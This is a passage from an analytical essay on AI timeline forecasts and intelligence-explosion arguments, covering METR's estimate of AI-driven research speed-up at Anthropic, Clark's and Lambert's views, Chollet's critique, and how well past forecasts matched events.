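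One of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's main model determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder to achieve than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has only eight parameters, which makes its assumptions easier to see, though they can still be wrong. In August, the AI Futures Project changed its preferred starting point from time horizons to how much AI speeds up coding.

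METR's November report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. This follows from METR's two main estimates, that the pace had doubled and that AI caused 80% of the doubling, which give 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

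All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI than on the best human researchers working without it. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The forecasters first extended several trends. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives a date in the second half of 2027, even if automation doesn't speed up progress any further. Extending the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gives late 2027. The forecasters also ran their main model many times with different parameters and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027.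 Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the date later.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from one company. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the forecast dates will be too early. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up implies that AI's own contribution was between about 1.2 and 2.4, if AI's share was 80%. If a model initially gave 1.7 a very low probability, its updated estimate should lean towards the low end of that range, and keeping only the runs that match 1.7 ignores this. But leaning low could also be a mistake, because a model that predicted such a small contribution may have the wrong structure.

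The dates also depend on how the speed-up changes from here. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a slightly under 50% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 and warns against treating it as the baseline. He points out that under exponential growth, small differences in acceleration change the dates a lot. He also thinks many forecasters who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already described their pace. Patel, who had argued that models lacked an essential ability to learn, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

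### Clark's forecast

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement will exist by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gives 30% for 2027. Clark co-founded Anthropic but bases the forecast mostly on public benchmarks. On one, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research, the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in fifteen months. On another, which has AI systems train small models for particular tasks, the leading systems scored 25–28%, about half the score of human teams.

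Clark's forecast assumes that ordinary engineering is enough. He thinks AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but that the field seldom needs them. In his account, researchers mostly enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. An AI that could do this could keep improving its successors, though more slowly than one with original ideas.

The experiments on AI researchers support both parts of this view. Agents have beaten earlier records by combining known methods, but they did badly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a new one. Clark's examples of original work in May were also modest. An AI had tried about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and produced 13 solutions, one of which the team considered interesting. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open problems that were more important. That makes it harder to argue that AI generally lacks originality,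 although a proof is much easier to check than an idea about how to train a model.

Clark's forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion, since full autonomy doesn't guarantee strong feedback.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | More than 3 years of progress in one year, after full automation | About 60% | Abundant labour speeds up research greatly without more chips |
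| Same | More than 10 years of progress in one year, after full automation | About 20% | Same |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | Software 100,000 times better within a year, after full automation | About 15% | Many gains need larger training runs |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that can build its successor alone, by the end of 2028 | At least 60% | Engineering is enough without radical ideas |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Likely | The acceleration at Anthropic is real and will last |
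| Same | AI able to do all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% | Same |

The forecasts in the first three rows cover what happens after automation, while the others cover when automation or something beyond it might arrive. Ho and Clark could therefore both be right if AI takes over the research by 2028 and progress then speeds up only moderately. Tadepalli's 49% is a share of simulation runs, so it doesn't belong in this table.

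### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert agrees that models already help improve themselves, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because he thinks friction will use up more and more of the gains.

Some of the friction arises because only narrow research can be automated. An agent can lower a single test score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. When Lambert was a doctoral student, many people were excited about software that would design AI models automatically, but it never changed his job. He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people can direct 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions. Managers will also keep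 deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing.

Lambert's conclusion follows only if people remain in charge of the hardest decisions or AI managers run into the same limits as people. Davidson and Houlden explicitly assume that no human bottlenecks remain after full automation. Clark points out that agents already supervise other agents, and Lambert answers that the agents will soon have trouble finding useful tasks too.

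A self-improvement loop can lose half of every gain to friction and still accelerate, because later rounds can be shorter than earlier ones. This is the best reply to Lambert, whose argument works only if the losses grow as the loop gets stronger. Duplicated work does grow with the number of agents, but r already accounts for that and could still be above 1. His argument therefore needs a measurement that he doesn't provide. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic also suggests that friction hasn't yet cancelled the gains, at least on well-specified tasks.

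### The complexity brake

Lambert also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's 2011 argument that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. According to the summary quoted in Interconnects, patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have fallen since, which suggests that human creativity has diminishing returns.

Discoveries tend to get harder, as Allen argued, but the patent figures come from a period when people did all the research. In a self-improvement loop, each advance also adds research labour, so the rising difficulty stops acceleration only if r is below 1. Estimates of r are well below 1 for the whole US economy, but for AI software some are below 1 and others are above it.

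Allen also assumed that engineers would need a deep understanding of human intelligence before they could reproduce it. Companies have since built very capable models without that understanding. A self-improvement loop might still require it later, but there is no sign of this in past progress.

### Chollet's argument from science

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that a person's ability to solve problems comes from their surroundings, education and culture as well as their brain. He concluded that an AI with a better "brain" would soon run into limits elsewhere. He also treated science as an existing self-improvement loop, since discoveries lead to better tools and methods for making more discoveries. In his view, scientific progress had been roughly linear even though the number of people and amount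 of money in science had grown exponentially.

This argument depends on AI research behaving like science as a whole. In the best reply to the historical comparison, Yudkowsky argued later that year that science had never been able to improve scientists' brains, so its record leaves out the most important part of the loop. The choice of measure also affects whether scientific progress counts as linear, as it does for chess programs.

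Chollet's point about surroundings holds up better, because AI research depends on experiments, data and reliable feedback. Much of this is available inside a data centre, which makes AI research easier to automate than medicine or physics. Chollet's argument is strongest as a reason to expect bottlenecks. To show that they would prevent an intelligence explosion, he would have had to show how much they would limit progress.

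### The track record

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a forecaster could have done well by assuming that whatever company leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

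Todd's forecasts were better than most, but some were still far too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

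Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7%. But they underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment so far.

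This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence on whether the loop will accelerate, because a forecaster who misjudges the speed of progress can still be right about its shape. Suppose time horizons go from doubling every seven months to every four, then keep that pace. Anyone who expected the old rate will be further off every year, even though growth is still exponential. Todd's explanation for his own errors fits this example. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. More money and chips could have sustained it without any help from AI.

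The scoring also covers a period when people still directed nearly all AI research. No company has fully automated that research yet, so nobody can score forecasts about what would happen if one did, such as Davidson and Houlden's 60%.

*AI 2027* predicted measurable progress more accurately than it predicted AI's effect on the speed of research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. That made it one of the more accurate forecasts. However, the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. According to a discussion at Second Thoughts, the forecasters' own estimate was that AI's contribution to speeding up research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

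By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Rapid change at Anthropic and the use of METR's new estimate may each explain part of that reversal. Whatever the causes, the group's good record of forecasting benchmarks had not helped it predict the acceleration.
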